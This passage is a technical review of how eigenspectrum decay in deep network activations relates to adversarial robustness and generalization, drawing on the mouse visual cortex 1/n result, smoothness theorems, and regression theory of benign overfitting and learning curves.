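# Eigenspectrum decay in deep network representations and its links to robustness and generalization

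## What an activation eigenspectrum is and where the 1/n claim came from

An artificial neural network passes an input, such as a photograph, through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit produces a number, called its activation, for every input. A layer's activations together form the network's representation of the input at that depth. Across many inputs, these activations vary far more in some directions than in others. An activation eigenspectrum lists the variance along each direction, from largest to smallest.

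In many trained networks, the nth variance in this list is roughly proportional to n^(−α), where α, the spectral exponent, sets how fast the variance decays with rank. Interest in α dates from 2019, when the neuroscientist Stringer and colleagues reported an exponent close to 1 in the visual cortex of mice and argued mathematically that a slower decay would make a neural code fragile. Machine learning researchers reasoned that if cortex has a 1/n spectrum and is hard to fool, an artificial network with the same spectrum might be too, or might cope better with images it had never seen.

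### From a table of activations to an exponent

Show a network N inputs, record the d units of one layer, and the result is a table X with a row for each input and a column for each unit. After subtracting each column's mean, the covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N} X^\top X .$$

Entry (i, j) of this d-by-d matrix measures how units i and j vary together, and the diagonal holds each unit's variance. Because Σ is symmetric, it has d mutually perpendicular eigenvectors. Each is a weighted combination of units, and its eigenvalue is the variance of the activations along it. Principal component analysis finds these eigenvectors. If two units each have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, both eigenvalues are 1. If they are instead perfectly correlated, the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The total variance is the same, but all of it lies along one direction.

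Now sort the eigenvalues and suppose that $\lambda_n = c\,n^{-\alpha}$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log \lambda_n = \log c - \alpha \log n ,$$

so a plot of log eigenvalue against log rank is a straight line with slope −α. Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues, in *α-ReQ*, a paper from the 2022 NeurIPS conference, estimate α in just this way, by fitting a line to the plotted eigenvalues of layers in standard image classifiers. An exponent of 0 means a flat spectrum, with equal variance in every direction; transforming activations to make them so is known as whitening. A large exponent means that a few directions hold nearly everything.

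A network's eigenspectrum need not follow a straight line. Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, point out that the eigenvalues depend on the architecture, initial weights and training, and that there is no prior reason to expect these to produce a power law. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, plotted spectra for image models with about 1,000 features and found curves that stay nearly flat over most ranks and then drop sharply, which a single slope describes badly. In practice, researchers fit the line to a chosen range of ranks. Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), for example, used ranks 10 to 999 in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*.

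Weight matrices have spectra as well, and these are a different object. A layer computes its activations as

$$x^{l} = \phi\left(W^{l} x^{l-1} + b^{l}\right),$$

where $W^l$ holds the layer's weights, $b^l$ its biases, and φ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each unit. Once training ends, the weights stay the same whatever the network looks at. The activation covariance depends on the inputs too. Without the nonlinearity the relation is exact, $\Sigma^{l} = W^{l}\,\Sigma^{l-1} (W^{l})^\top$, and only when the incoming activations are already white do the eigenvalues of $\Sigma^l$ reduce to the squared singular values of the weight matrix. Swap photographs for line drawings and the activation eigenspectrum will generally change while the weight spectrum cannot. The 1/n claim concerns activations, and a result about the decay of weight spectra neither supports nor undermines it directly.

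### Counting directions

The exponent describes the rate of decay. Often researchers want a count instead: how many directions does the representation effectively use? The ordinary rank of the matrix, the number of nonzero eigenvalues, is a poor answer, because rounding error alone can turn a zero into a tiny positive number. Several smoother measures exist under the general name of effective rank. One is the participation ratio,

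$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_n \lambda_n\right)^2}{\sum_n \lambda_n^2} .$$

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is exactly k. If one of the k is slightly smaller than the others, the ratio is between k − 1 and k, which is why *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a softer lower bound on the rank. The ratio ranges from 1, when all variance lies along one direction, to d, when the spectrum is flat.

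Another is the entropy rank. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, took its formula from a 2007 paper by Roy and Vetterli and made it a score for networks that learn without human labels, a kind of training known as self-supervised learning. It starts from the singular values $\sigma_k$ of the feature matrix itself, scales them to sum to 1, and takes the exponential of their Shannon entropy:

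$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j} .$$

Garrido and colleagues also add a tiny constant to each $p_k$ for numerical stability. For centred features, the singular values are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues decay with exponent α, the singular values decay with exponent α/2, so the entropy rank is computed from a spectrum with a much gentler slope than the one on the eigenvalue plot.

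A worked example makes the difference plain. Take 1,000 eigenvalues proportional to n^(−α). At α = 1 they sum to 7.485 and their squares sum to 1.644, so the participation ratio is 7.485² / 1.644, or about 34. The same arithmetic for other exponents gives:

| α | Share of variance in first direction | Directions needed for 90% of variance | Participation ratio | Entropy rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
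| 0 | 0.1% | 900 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 815 | 510 | 959 |
| 1 | 13.4% | 473 | 34 | 787 |
| 2 | 60.8% | 6 | 2.5 | 180 |

In the row for α = 1, the same spectrum has 34 effective dimensions by participation ratio and 787 by effective rank, both standard measures. They differ partly because the participation ratio squares the eigenvalues, so the largest ones dominate it, whereas the entropy used in effective rank gives real weight to the long tail of small ones. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which applies both measures to text embeddings, gives the same reason for their disagreement when the tail is heavy. The rest of the gap arises because effective rank is computed here from singular values, which scale as the square roots of the eigenvalues. Taking the entropy over eigenvalues instead would reduce 787 to 180.

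α also does not determine the effective rank, even when the fit is perfect. Lowering the first nine eigenvalues of the 1/n spectrum in the table to the value of the tenth leaves the slope of a line fitted from rank 10 onward at exactly −1. The entropy rank rises only from 787 to 833, but the participation ratio rises from 34 to 159. A tail exponent near 1 is thus compatible with very different estimates of how many directions matter, so it helps to check which quantity each study measures before comparing two results.

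### The mouse recordings

According to *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, most earlier studies of covariance in human and monkey visual cortex used it to reduce the data to a few leading dimensions. Stringer and colleagues looked at the whole spectrum. They recorded about 10,000 neurons at once in primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of cortex to process signals from the eyes, while awake mice viewed 2,800 natural images. The covariance matrix has the same form as before, with neurons in place of units. From about the tenth eigenvalue onward, the variances followed a power law with α close to 1.

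Photographs have a power-law spectrum of their own, but the 1/n scaling in the cortex persisted when the experimenters whitened the images. The spectrum of the images is therefore unlikely to explain the spectrum in the cortex.

Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, describe two older ideas about neural coding that predict different spectra. The first is that neurons should remove redundancy from their inputs and spread information over as many directions as possible, which predicts a nearly flat spectrum. The second is that activity should stay within a few dimensions, where noise does less harm, which predicts rapid decay. A 1/n spectrum falls between the two. According to Kong and colleagues, the leading directions carry coarse features of the image and later ones carry progressively finer detail. With slow decay, fine detail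 makes up much of the response, so a tiny change to the image could alter the response a great deal, whereas fast decay leaves almost no fine detail. Stringer and colleagues proved that in the limit of infinitely many neurons, the spectrum of a smooth code cannot decay more slowly than a critical rate, which for natural images is close to 1/n. They conjectured that cortex sits near this limit because doing so balances expressiveness (keeping different images apart) against robustness.

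Kong and colleagues also found an exponent near 1 in macaque V1, but they had data from only 166 neurons and caution that the estimate may not have converged. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) disputes the mouse result, arguing that a broken power law, with a steeper exponent for the later ranks, fits the data better. Tatsukawa and Teramae accept the power law but reject the conjectured reason for it, because in their model a slower decay does not reduce the information a decoder can recover.

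### Two claims about artificial networks

The mouse finding gave rise to two claims about artificial networks, and they need different tests.

Generalization is a network's performance on inputs that were not in its training data. Work on spectra often uses the word more broadly, for how useful the network's features are for a new task. Researchers usually measure this with a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the frozen network's activations for a new set of images. For instance, Agrawal and colleagues take networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and test their features on MIT67, a set of indoor scenes. Because the classifier can only weight and add the activations, its accuracy indicates what information is easy to read out from the representation.

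Adversarial robustness is accuracy under attack. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input, often too small for a person to notice, that someone has chosen in order to cause an error. Random noise of the same size usually does far less damage. The two standard attacks both use the gradient of the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to raise it. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step. For an image s with label y,

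$$\tilde{s} = s + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_s L(f(s), y)\right),$$

so that almost every pixel moves by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever increases the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient each time, and after each step clips the total change so that no pixel has moved by more than ε. Nassar and colleagues used 40 such steps. The iterated attack is generally the harder one to withstand, because a single step relies on the slope at the original image and the loss may curve away from it. A robustness figure means little without the attack and the value of ε that go with it.

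The robustness claim is that a network whose activations have α near 1 will lose less accuracy under such attacks than one whose spectrum decays more slowly. Nassar and colleagues, including Kenneth Harris from the original mouse study, tested this by training networks with a penalty that pushes the spectrum toward 1/n. The generalization claim is that classifiers are most accurate on new data when they use features with α near 1. Ghosh, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning*, measured α across architectures and training objectives with generalization in mind. Agrawal and colleagues developed the claim in full and reported that the best representations have an α close to 1.

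Evidence for the robustness claim does not carry over to the generalization claim, or vice versa. Kong and colleagues point out that ordinary image classifiers match people on many recognition tasks but still fail on perturbations that people cannot see, so good generalization does not guarantee robustness. The claims also differ in whether they imply an optimal exponent. Fragility is a reason to avoid slow decay, but it gives no reason to prefer an exponent of 1 to an exponent of 3, so the argument against very steep spectra has to come from expressiveness. Under the generalization claim, there is an optimal exponent, and generalization is worse both above and below it.

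Entropy rank, another score computed from the same spectrum, does not peak at that optimum. Garrido and colleagues argue that, among networks trained by the same method, higher entropy rank tends to go with better performance, and Arputharaj and colleagues confirm with synthetic spectra that entropy rank is greatest at α = 0. Flattening the spectrum of a network at α = 2 would therefore improve both scores, but at α = 0.5 it would raise the entropy rank while moving α further from the optimum.

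## Why slow decay was thought to make a representation fragile

The case against slow decay rests on the smoothness theorem of Stringer and colleagues, whose exact threshold depends on the dimension of the inputs. Take a set of inputs that d numbers are enough to specify, such as striped patterns that differ only in their angle (d = 1) or in their angle and stripe width (d = 2). Mathematicians call such a set a d-dimensional manifold. A neural code is differentiable on it if, for small enough changes to the input, the response changes in proportion. According to the theorem, if infinitely many neurons respond to these inputs through a differentiable map, the eigenvalues must fall faster than

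$$n^{-(1 + 2/d)} .$$

The critical exponent is 3 for d = 1, 2 for d = 2, 1.2 for d = 10 and 1.02 for d = 100. It approaches 1, the exponent of a 1/n spectrum, as d becomes very large, as it probably is for natural images. Consistent with this, Stringer and colleagues found larger exponents in mouse cortex when they showed stimuli from lower-dimensional sets. Nassar and colleagues did not know d for the handwritten digits that their networks classified. They assumed that it was large enough to make 1 + 2/d roughly 1, and therefore chose a 1/n target spectrum.

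### The threshold on a torus

A special case shows where the 2/d comes from. In this case, each of the d input coordinates is an angle, so the inputs form a torus, and the similarity of the responses to two inputs depends only on the difference between the inputs. Each principal component of the population is then a sine or cosine wave over the torus. Tatsukawa and Teramae build their model of cortex from such waves. With a single angle θ, their nth pair of neurons responds with $n^{-\alpha/2}\cos n\theta$ and $n^{-\alpha/2}\sin n\theta$.

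A wave on the torus has a whole-number frequency along each of the d angles, and its overall frequency k is the length of the vector that these numbers form. The number of such vectors with length at most k grows as k^d, like the volume of a ball. If slower waves carry more variance, so that rank follows frequency, the nth wave has a frequency of order n^(1/d). Differentiating a wave multiplies its amplitude by its frequency, and therefore multiplies its variance by the frequency squared, n^(2/d). Adding up all the waves gives

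$$\text{mean squared gradient} \;\propto\; \sum_n n^{2/d}\, n^{-\alpha} = \sum_n n^{2/d - \alpha} .$$

An infinite sum of n^(−p) is finite only when p is greater than 1. Here p is α − 2/d, so the gradient is finite only when α is greater than 1 + 2/d.

In the same model, a code just below the threshold, with α between 1 and 1 + 2/d, is continuous and has finite total variance, but it has no gradient. It would be fragile in the sense that small perturbations move the response disproportionately far. Waves with frequencies above about 1/δ change completely over a distance δ. They occupy the ranks beyond about δ^(−d) and together hold variance of order δ^(d(α−1)), so a perturbation of size δ moves the response by an amount of order δ^(d(α−1)/2). At α = 1 + 1/d this is the square root of δ, so a perturbation of 0.0001 moves the response by about 0.01, a hundred times as far as in a code that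 responds in proportion.

Results for infinitely wide networks agree with this. Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, derived the smoothness and spectrum of two codes for inputs on a sphere. Both use the ReLU activation function, which passes positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The first code consists of the activations of a layer with random weights. When its eigenvalues are ranked by size, they decay with an exponent of 1 + 3/d, above the threshold. This code is Lipschitz, meaning its response changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. He, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks*, obtained the same exponent for ReLU units with biases. The second code consists of the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights, and its exponent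 is 1 + 1/d, below the threshold. Bietti and Mairal proved that this code is not Lipschitz and that its response can change as the square root of the distance between inputs, the same rate as in the torus calculation.

### Finite layers

Several researchers have applied the theorem to trained networks. Kong and colleagues interpreted it as predicting that small perturbations can cause unbounded changes in the response when the exponent is below 1, and they linked this to the existence of adversarial examples. *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025) attributes the weak robustness of conventionally trained networks to slow decay in the later part of their spectra. In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) fed images of a moving dot through a network and projected its activations onto random directions.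 They described the resulting curves as discontinuous in layers with slow decay.

This last description cannot be literally true of a finite network. Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, use a standard bound: if the activation function never has a slope above 1, the size of the gradient of a layer's activations with respect to the input is at most the product of the largest singular values of the weight matrices up to that layer. ReLU and most other common activation functions meet this condition or have a similar limit on bounded inputs. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, also note that fully connected ReLU networks and convolutional networks are Lipschitz. The bound does not depend on the exponent α, so even a network with a perfectly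 flat spectrum has a finite gradient.

A finite bound can still be large. Ten layers whose largest singular values are all 3 have a bound of 3^10, or 59,049, and a network that came anywhere near it would be extremely easy to fool. For a finite layer, it is therefore more useful to ask how much the gradient grows as the decay slows. We can estimate this with the torus model by stopping the sums at 1,000 waves, where the first wave has a frequency of 1. The table shows the mean squared gradient divided by the total variance, which removes the effect of scaling all activations up or down.

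| α | d = 2 | d = 10 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 501 | 3.3 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 341 | 2.9 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 134 | 2.1 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 1.1 | 1.01 |

With two input dimensions, the spectrum has a large effect on the ratio, which falls by a factor of 29 when α rises from 1 to 2. The effect is much smaller with ten dimensions, because a ten-dimensional torus has so many low-frequency waves that even the thousandth has a frequency of only about 2. The ratio therefore cannot exceed 4 under any spectrum, and raising α from 0.5 to 1 lowers the typical gradient, the square root of the ratio, by about 16%. These figures assume that the nth wave has a squared frequency of exactly n^(2/d). Counting the actual waves on the torus lowers the ratio at α = 1 to about 43 for d = 2 and 1.7 for d = 10, but the contrast remains.

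The column for d = 100 is a problem for the robustness claim. The threshold is close to 1 only if the inputs have many dimensions, and with that many dimensions, falling below it barely increases the mean squared gradient of a layer of ordinary width. At d = 100, even whitening the layer raises the mean squared gradient by only about 6% over its value at α = 1.

Nassar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem concerns infinitely many neurons, but they point to evidence that sufficiently wide networks behave much like infinite ones. That is true of many properties, but here the approach to the limit is very slow. At d = 10 and α = 1, where the infinite sum diverges, going from 1,000 waves to a million raises the ratio from 2.1 to 5.2. A network of practical size should therefore show no sudden change in behaviour at the critical exponent.

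### Smooth codes and robust classifiers

The theorem makes fast eigenvalue decay necessary for a smooth code, but fast decay is not sufficient, even with infinitely many neurons. The torus calculation assumed that the largest variances belong to the slowest waves, which gives the smallest possible gradient for a given list of eigenvalues. If the gradient is infinite under that arrangement, it is infinite under every other. But other codes can have the same eigenvalues and a larger gradient. For example, a code consisting of a single neuron that outputs 1 for angles in one half of a circle and 0 in the other has one nonzero eigenvalue, which is the fastest decay possible. Yet at two points on the circle, an arbitrarily small change to the input flips the neuron's response.

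A classifier adds further steps between the code and the error. Yang and colleagues define the adversarial distance of an image x as the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify it. For perturbations within a chosen radius R, they prove that

$$\Delta_x \;\ge\; \frac{\theta_x \,\lVert \Phi(x) \rVert}{\max_{\lVert y - x \rVert \le R} \lVert \nabla \Phi(y) \rVert} .$$

Here Φ(x) is the vector of features that the final linear layer receives, and $\theta_x$ is the cosine of the angle between Φ(x) and the difference between the final layer's weights for the correct and competing classes. The denominator is the largest gradient near x, in the most sensitive direction. The eigenspectrum determines neither $\theta_x$, which depends on the final layer's weights, nor the denominator, because it summarizes variance over the whole set of inputs, while an attacker needs only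 one sensitive direction at one image.

Faster decay can make a representation more sensitive to perturbations in the worst direction, which is the opposite of the expected effect. In a linear layer with 1,000 white inputs, 1,000 units and total variance fixed at 1, the gradient is the weight matrix, whose squared singular values are the eigenvalues of the activation covariance. The mean squared gradient is then the same for every α, so random noise of a given size moves the activations equally far on average. But the squared amplification in the worst direction is the first eigenvalue, which is 0.001 for a flat spectrum, 0.134 at α = 1 and 0.608 at α = 2. An adversarial perturbation in that direction moves the activations about 12 times as far as random noise of the same size at α = 1, and about 25 times as far at α = 2.

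This is consistent with the torus result. On the torus, a few input coordinates drive many units, so the extra directions can carry variance only through waves of higher and higher frequency. The linear layer has as many input dimensions as units, so it can have variance in every direction without such waves. Real networks presumably lie between these two cases.

Barsbey and colleagues develop the worst-direction argument for real networks, but for weight matrices rather than activations. Compressible weights, such as those whose strength lies in a few singular directions, save memory and computation. But for a given overall size, they can also amplify inputs more along those directions. In experiments with several architectures and datasets, attacks exploited these sensitive directions, and the loss of robustness persisted under adversarial training. Because weight and activation spectra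 can differ, this is only indirect evidence about α, but it is a good reason to doubt that faster decay is always safer.

The readout can also make a sensitive code harmless. Tatsukawa and Teramae calculate the Fisher information of their model, which measures how precisely the best possible decoder can recover the input. If G is the squared gradient, $\sigma_0$ the noise in each neuron and $\sigma_1$ the noise in the input, then for a single angle

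$$I = \frac{G}{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_1^2\, G} .$$

As α falls to the critical value, G goes to infinity and I rises to $1/\sigma_1^2$, where it stays for all smaller exponents. Precision does not collapse, because a decoder can rely on the slow waves, which remain intact. When Tatsukawa and Teramae removed the neurons for the fastest waves first, the decoder's error hardly grew until few neurons were left, whereas removing those for the slowest waves first increased it much earlier. Their analysis assumes small random noise and a decoder that knows the code, but an attacker chooses the perturbation, and a trained classifier may well use the fast waves if they help it fit the training images. So the result shows only that a code and the decision based on it can differ in sensitivity, not that slow decay is safe for a classifier.

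### What remains to test

Without the infinite limit, the theory predicts only that, among layers of equal width that respond to the same inputs, those with slower decay should tend to have a larger mean squared gradient relative to their total variance. It no longer predicts that networks become fragile as α drops below 1. The effect on the gradient should be strong when inputs have few dimensions and grow faint as the number of dimensions increases. Whether a larger gradient reduces adversarial robustness is a separate empirical question, so a good test has to measure the spectrum, the gradient and the robustness of the same networks.

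Holzhausen, Merlid and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring mechanisms of Neural Robustness*, made all three measurements on small networks that classify the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10. Forcing a 1/n spectrum lowered the gradient but did not improve robustness, while penalizing the weights or the gradient made the networks smoother and more robust without producing a power law. Holzhausen and colleagues suggest that finite width partly explains the mismatch with theory. The robust networks that Kong and colleagues examined also had exponents well below 1, which would be hard to explain if 1 were a real boundary.

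A gradient also describes only the effect of vanishingly small changes to the input, whereas an attack changes the input by a finite amount. In *Scalar Smoothness Is One Point on a Besov Spectrum*, Kim and Kratsios (2026) argue that no single smoothness number captures how a network's response depends on the size, direction and location of a perturbation, and they propose measuring roughness across all three. When they suppressed roughness specifically along the directions of the noise, image classifiers became more robust to it.

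The best test of the spectral theory would use synthetic images whose dimension d is small and known. At d = 2, the torus model predicts a 29-fold difference in the mean squared gradient between α = 1 and α = 2, which would be easy to detect. Natural photographs have a high and uncertain dimension, and the difference predicted for them is so small that ordinary variation in the weights or readout could hide it.

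## What theory says about spectral decay and generalization

The theory behind the generalization claim comes from linear regression on a frozen layer's activations, or features. This resembles training a linear probe, except that the weighted sum of features predicts a number instead of a class. Because the features are fixed, we can calculate the expected error on new inputs from the eigenspectrum, the number N of training examples, the label noise, and the target, which is the function the labels would follow without noise.

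### Fitting noisy labels without harm

When there are more features than training examples, many choices of weights fit every training label exactly, including the noise. Gradient descent started from zero finds the smallest such weights. Deep networks often fit noisy labels perfectly and still predict well, despite textbook warnings that such a fit will predict badly. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) works out when the smallest exact fit still predicts well. It assumes squared error, label noise with variance σ², and features whose components along the covariance eigenvectors are independent and have no heavy tails.

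Their answer uses two effective ranks of the spectrum that remains after removing the first k eigenvalues:

$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{\left(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2} .$$

The second is simply the participation ratio of the remaining eigenvalues. Let k\* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times N. If k\* is small compared with N, fitting the noise adds an error of order

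$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{N} + \frac{N}{R_{k^*}}\right).$$

The k\* leading directions behave as in ordinary regression, where estimating k\* weights from N noisy examples adds an error of about k\*/N. The remaining directions absorb the rest of the noise. If there are far more than N of them, all with similarly small variance, the noise spreads across many weights, and a new input varies too little along any one direction for the error in its weight to affect the prediction much. Overfitting is benign if the total added error goes to zero as N grows.

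For an infinite power-law spectrum with α above 1, the eigenvalues beyond rank k sum to about k^(1−α)/(α−1), so r_k is about k/(α−1). It reaches a multiple of N only when k is itself proportional to N, and k\*/N never vanishes. With α at or below 1, the eigenvalues have an infinite sum, which the theorem rules out. Between these cases lies a narrow gap. Bartlett and colleagues considered eigenvalues of the form

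$$\lambda_k = k^{-\alpha}\,\ln^{-\beta}(k+1)$$

and proved that overfitting is benign only when α = 1 and β is greater than 1. The logarithm makes the eigenvalues fall just fast enough to have a finite sum. A pure 1/n spectrum fails the condition.

Ghosh et al. and Agrawal et al. both cite this theorem as a reason to expect good generalization near α = 1. But even in the special case, both terms of the added error shrink as 1/ln N, so going from a thousand examples to a million only halves the added error.

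The condition is also much looser for a finite number of features, as long as that number grows faster than N. In one example from Bartlett and colleagues, the eigenvalues fall exponentially and then level off at a small constant. Overfitting is then benign if the flat part contains far more than N directions and its total variance is small compared with N, though not exponentially small. The fast initial decay does no harm because the flat part absorbs the noise. Slow power laws can also meet the conditions, for instance when α = 0.5 and the number of features grows as N^1.5. A pure power law with a fixed exponent above 1 still fails, since cutting off its tail can only reduce r_k. Bartlett and colleagues regard slow decay in a large but finite space as the typical case of benign overfitting, and the exact rate required in infinite dimensions as unusual.

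How much does it cost to miss the condition? Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, answered this for kernel regression, which is linear regression on a possibly infinite set of features defined by a similarity function, the kernel. For an exact fit with α above 1, they found that the test error, measured on noisy labels, approaches

$$\alpha\,\sigma^2 .$$

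The best possible error is the noise variance, σ². A power-law exponent of α = 1.1 adds 10% to it, and α = 2 adds 100%. This is called tempered overfitting. The added error rises smoothly as α increases from 1, and the error grows without limit only when the eigenvalues fall faster than any power law.

Mallinar and colleagues also showed that with any fixed positive ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, overfitting is benign for every α above 1. They expect the same of wide networks when training stops early, and their experiments were consistent with this. Networks that fit noisy image labels exactly kept making extra errors however large the training set was, while networks whose training stopped early came close to the best possible accuracy.

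α = 1 is special only for exact fits of noisy labels without regularization, and many linear probes are not such fits. For example, the final layer of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has 2,048 features, fewer than the 5,000 labelled training images in STL-10, so a linear regression on those features could not reproduce arbitrary noisy labels.

Other assumptions also matter. According to *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026), when the fit minimizes a different measure of weight size, overfitting can be benign for Gaussian data but not for other data, or the reverse. *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (2025) shows that when a few eigenvalues are far larger than the rest, whether overfitting is benign or catastrophic also depends on how well the target aligns with the large eigenvalues.

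### Where the target lies

Noise is only part of the error. The model also has to learn the target, and some targets are much easier to learn than others from the same features. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, derived an approximate formula for the average error along each eigenvector. Let v_n² be the target's power along direction n, meaning the part of its variance that lies there. For an exact fit to noiseless labels, the formula can be written as

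$$E_n = v_n^2\left(\frac{\kappa}{\lambda_n+\kappa}\right)^2 \frac{N}{N-\sum_j L_j^2}, \qquad L_j = \frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+\kappa},$$

where κ is the number that makes the L_j sum to N. It acts as a moving threshold. The model has largely learned the directions whose eigenvalues are well above κ and has barely begun on those well below it. As N grows, κ falls and the model learns further down the spectrum.

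Bordelon and colleagues checked this order of learning in simulations. With 20-dimensional inputs and a Gaussian kernel, the error dropped sharply at about 20 examples and again at about 210, the numbers of linear and quadratic directions. A four-layer network with 500 units per hidden layer learned a quadratic target only after about 200 examples and did not learn a fourth-degree target in the range tested. The theory also matched the learning curve of a network trained on handwritten digits. These networks were wide enough to behave like regression on fixed features. The formula does not describe a network whose features change substantially during training.

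We can use the formula to test whether one exponent suits every target. The table gives the predicted error for three targets, as a percentage of the target's variance, with 1,000 features, 100 training examples and no ridge penalty. Each target has its power spread evenly over the ranks shown. The last column gives the extra error from label noise, as a percentage of the noise variance, using Mallinar and colleagues' version of the formula for noisy labels.

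| α | Target in ranks 1–10 | Target in ranks 101–110 | Target in ranks 901–1,000 | Extra error from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 82% | 103% | 16% |
| 1 | 4% | 85% | 129% | 36% |
| 2 | 0.03% | 106% | 206% | 108% |

At α = 1, the same spectrum gives an error of 4% when the target lies in the leading directions and 129% when it lies in the tail. An error above 100% is worse than always predicting the average label. It occurs because the model has to fit the training labels exactly, so it uses the leading directions to fit variation that comes from the tail, which makes its predictions wrong for new inputs.

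The best exponent also depends on the target. Of the four values of α in the table, 2 is best for the leading target, 0.5 for the middle one and 0 for the tail, while 1 is best for none. Label noise favours slow decay, but it does not create an optimum at α = 1 either.

For targets that are spread over the whole spectrum, Bordelon and colleagues give the rate at which error falls with more data. If the eigenvalues decay as n^(−α) and the target's power as n^(−a), then for large N and no ridge penalty

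$$E \;\propto\; N^{-\min(a-1,\;2\alpha)} .$$

If α = 1.2 and the target's power falls quickly with rank, with a = 3, the exponent is min(2, 2.4) = 2, so ten times as much data cuts the error by a factor of 100. With the same spectrum but a long-tailed target, with a = 1.2, the exponent is only 0.2. Ten times as much data then cuts the error by 37%, and halving the error takes 32 times as much data.

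In both cases a − 1 is the smaller term, so the rate does not depend on α. Raising α from 1.2 to 2 would change neither exponent if the target's power stayed the same. With a fixed ridge penalty, Bordelon and colleagues find that the exponent is divided by α. Steeper decay then slows learning for a given a, because the penalty limits learning along directions with small eigenvalues.

*More is Better in Modern Machine Learning* (2023) shows that the target can affect whether overfitting is harmful. With a power-law target and little noise, fitting the training data closely can be the best strategy on the same spectra for which Mallinar and colleagues found it harmful under heavy noise.

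### Alignment in pretrained networks

Target alignment is the extent to which a target's power lies in the leading directions. In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) measured it in real image classifiers, comparing networks pretrained on ImageNet with randomly initialized networks of the same architectures. They used the derivatives of each network's output with respect to its weights as features, rather than its activations. The regression theory applies equally to these features, but their exponents may differ from those of any layer's activations.

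They modelled the eigenvalues as n^(−1−γ) and the target's squared weights along the eigenvectors as n^(−δ). With noiseless labels and the best ridge penalty, theory predicts that error falls as N^(−(γ+δ)). The target's power along a direction is its squared weight times the eigenvalue, so γ + δ equals a − 1 in the formula above. In the table below, α is 1 + γ.

| Dataset and network | State | α | δ | Predicted rate | Measured rate |
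|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | Random | 1.66 | −0.46 | 0.195 | 0.166 |
| | Pretrained | 1.35 | −0.15 | 0.204 | 0.188 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Random | 1.54 | −0.47 | 0.066 | 0.059 |
| | Pretrained | 1.27 | −0.09 | 0.181 | 0.162 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | Random | 1.48 | −0.47 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| | Pretrained | 1.26 | −0.13 | 0.128 | 0.124 |

Pretraining made the eigenvalues decay more slowly in every pair. For CIFAR-100, slower decay alone would have lowered the predicted rate by 0.225, but better alignment raised it by 0.338. Wei and colleagues conclude that pretrained features generalize better because of their alignment, despite their slower decay.

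These results make it hard to infer a cause from the correlation. In all three pairs, α moved closer to 1 and learning became faster, but in this model the improvement came from something that α does not measure. A plot of learning rate against distance from α = 1 would still seem to support the generalization claim for each pair.

### Training time against error

Agrawal and colleagues added two theorems of their own, which concern linear regression trained by gradient descent on features with a power-law spectrum. The first limits how steep the spectrum can usefully be. Gradient descent is stable only if its step size is below about 1/λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. At that step size, each update shrinks the remaining error along direction n by a fraction of about λ_n/λ₁, or n^(−α). Direction n therefore takes on the order of n^α updates, and the slowest of N directions sets the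 total:

$$T_{\text{convergence}} = O(N^{\alpha}) .$$

For 1,000 examples, N^α is about 32 at α = 0.5, 1,000 at α = 1 and a million at α = 2.

The second theorem is an argument against slow decay. It bounds the error on new data by a multiple of the share of variance that lies at or beyond some rank $\hat d$:

$$G(T) \le O\left(\frac{\sum_{i=\hat d}^{m} i^{-\alpha}}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} i^{-\alpha}}\right),$$

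where m is the rank of the covariance matrix. This share falls as α rises. With 1,000 eigenvalues, the ranks beyond the first 100 hold 70% of the variance at α = 0.5, 31% at α = 1 and 0.5% at α = 2.

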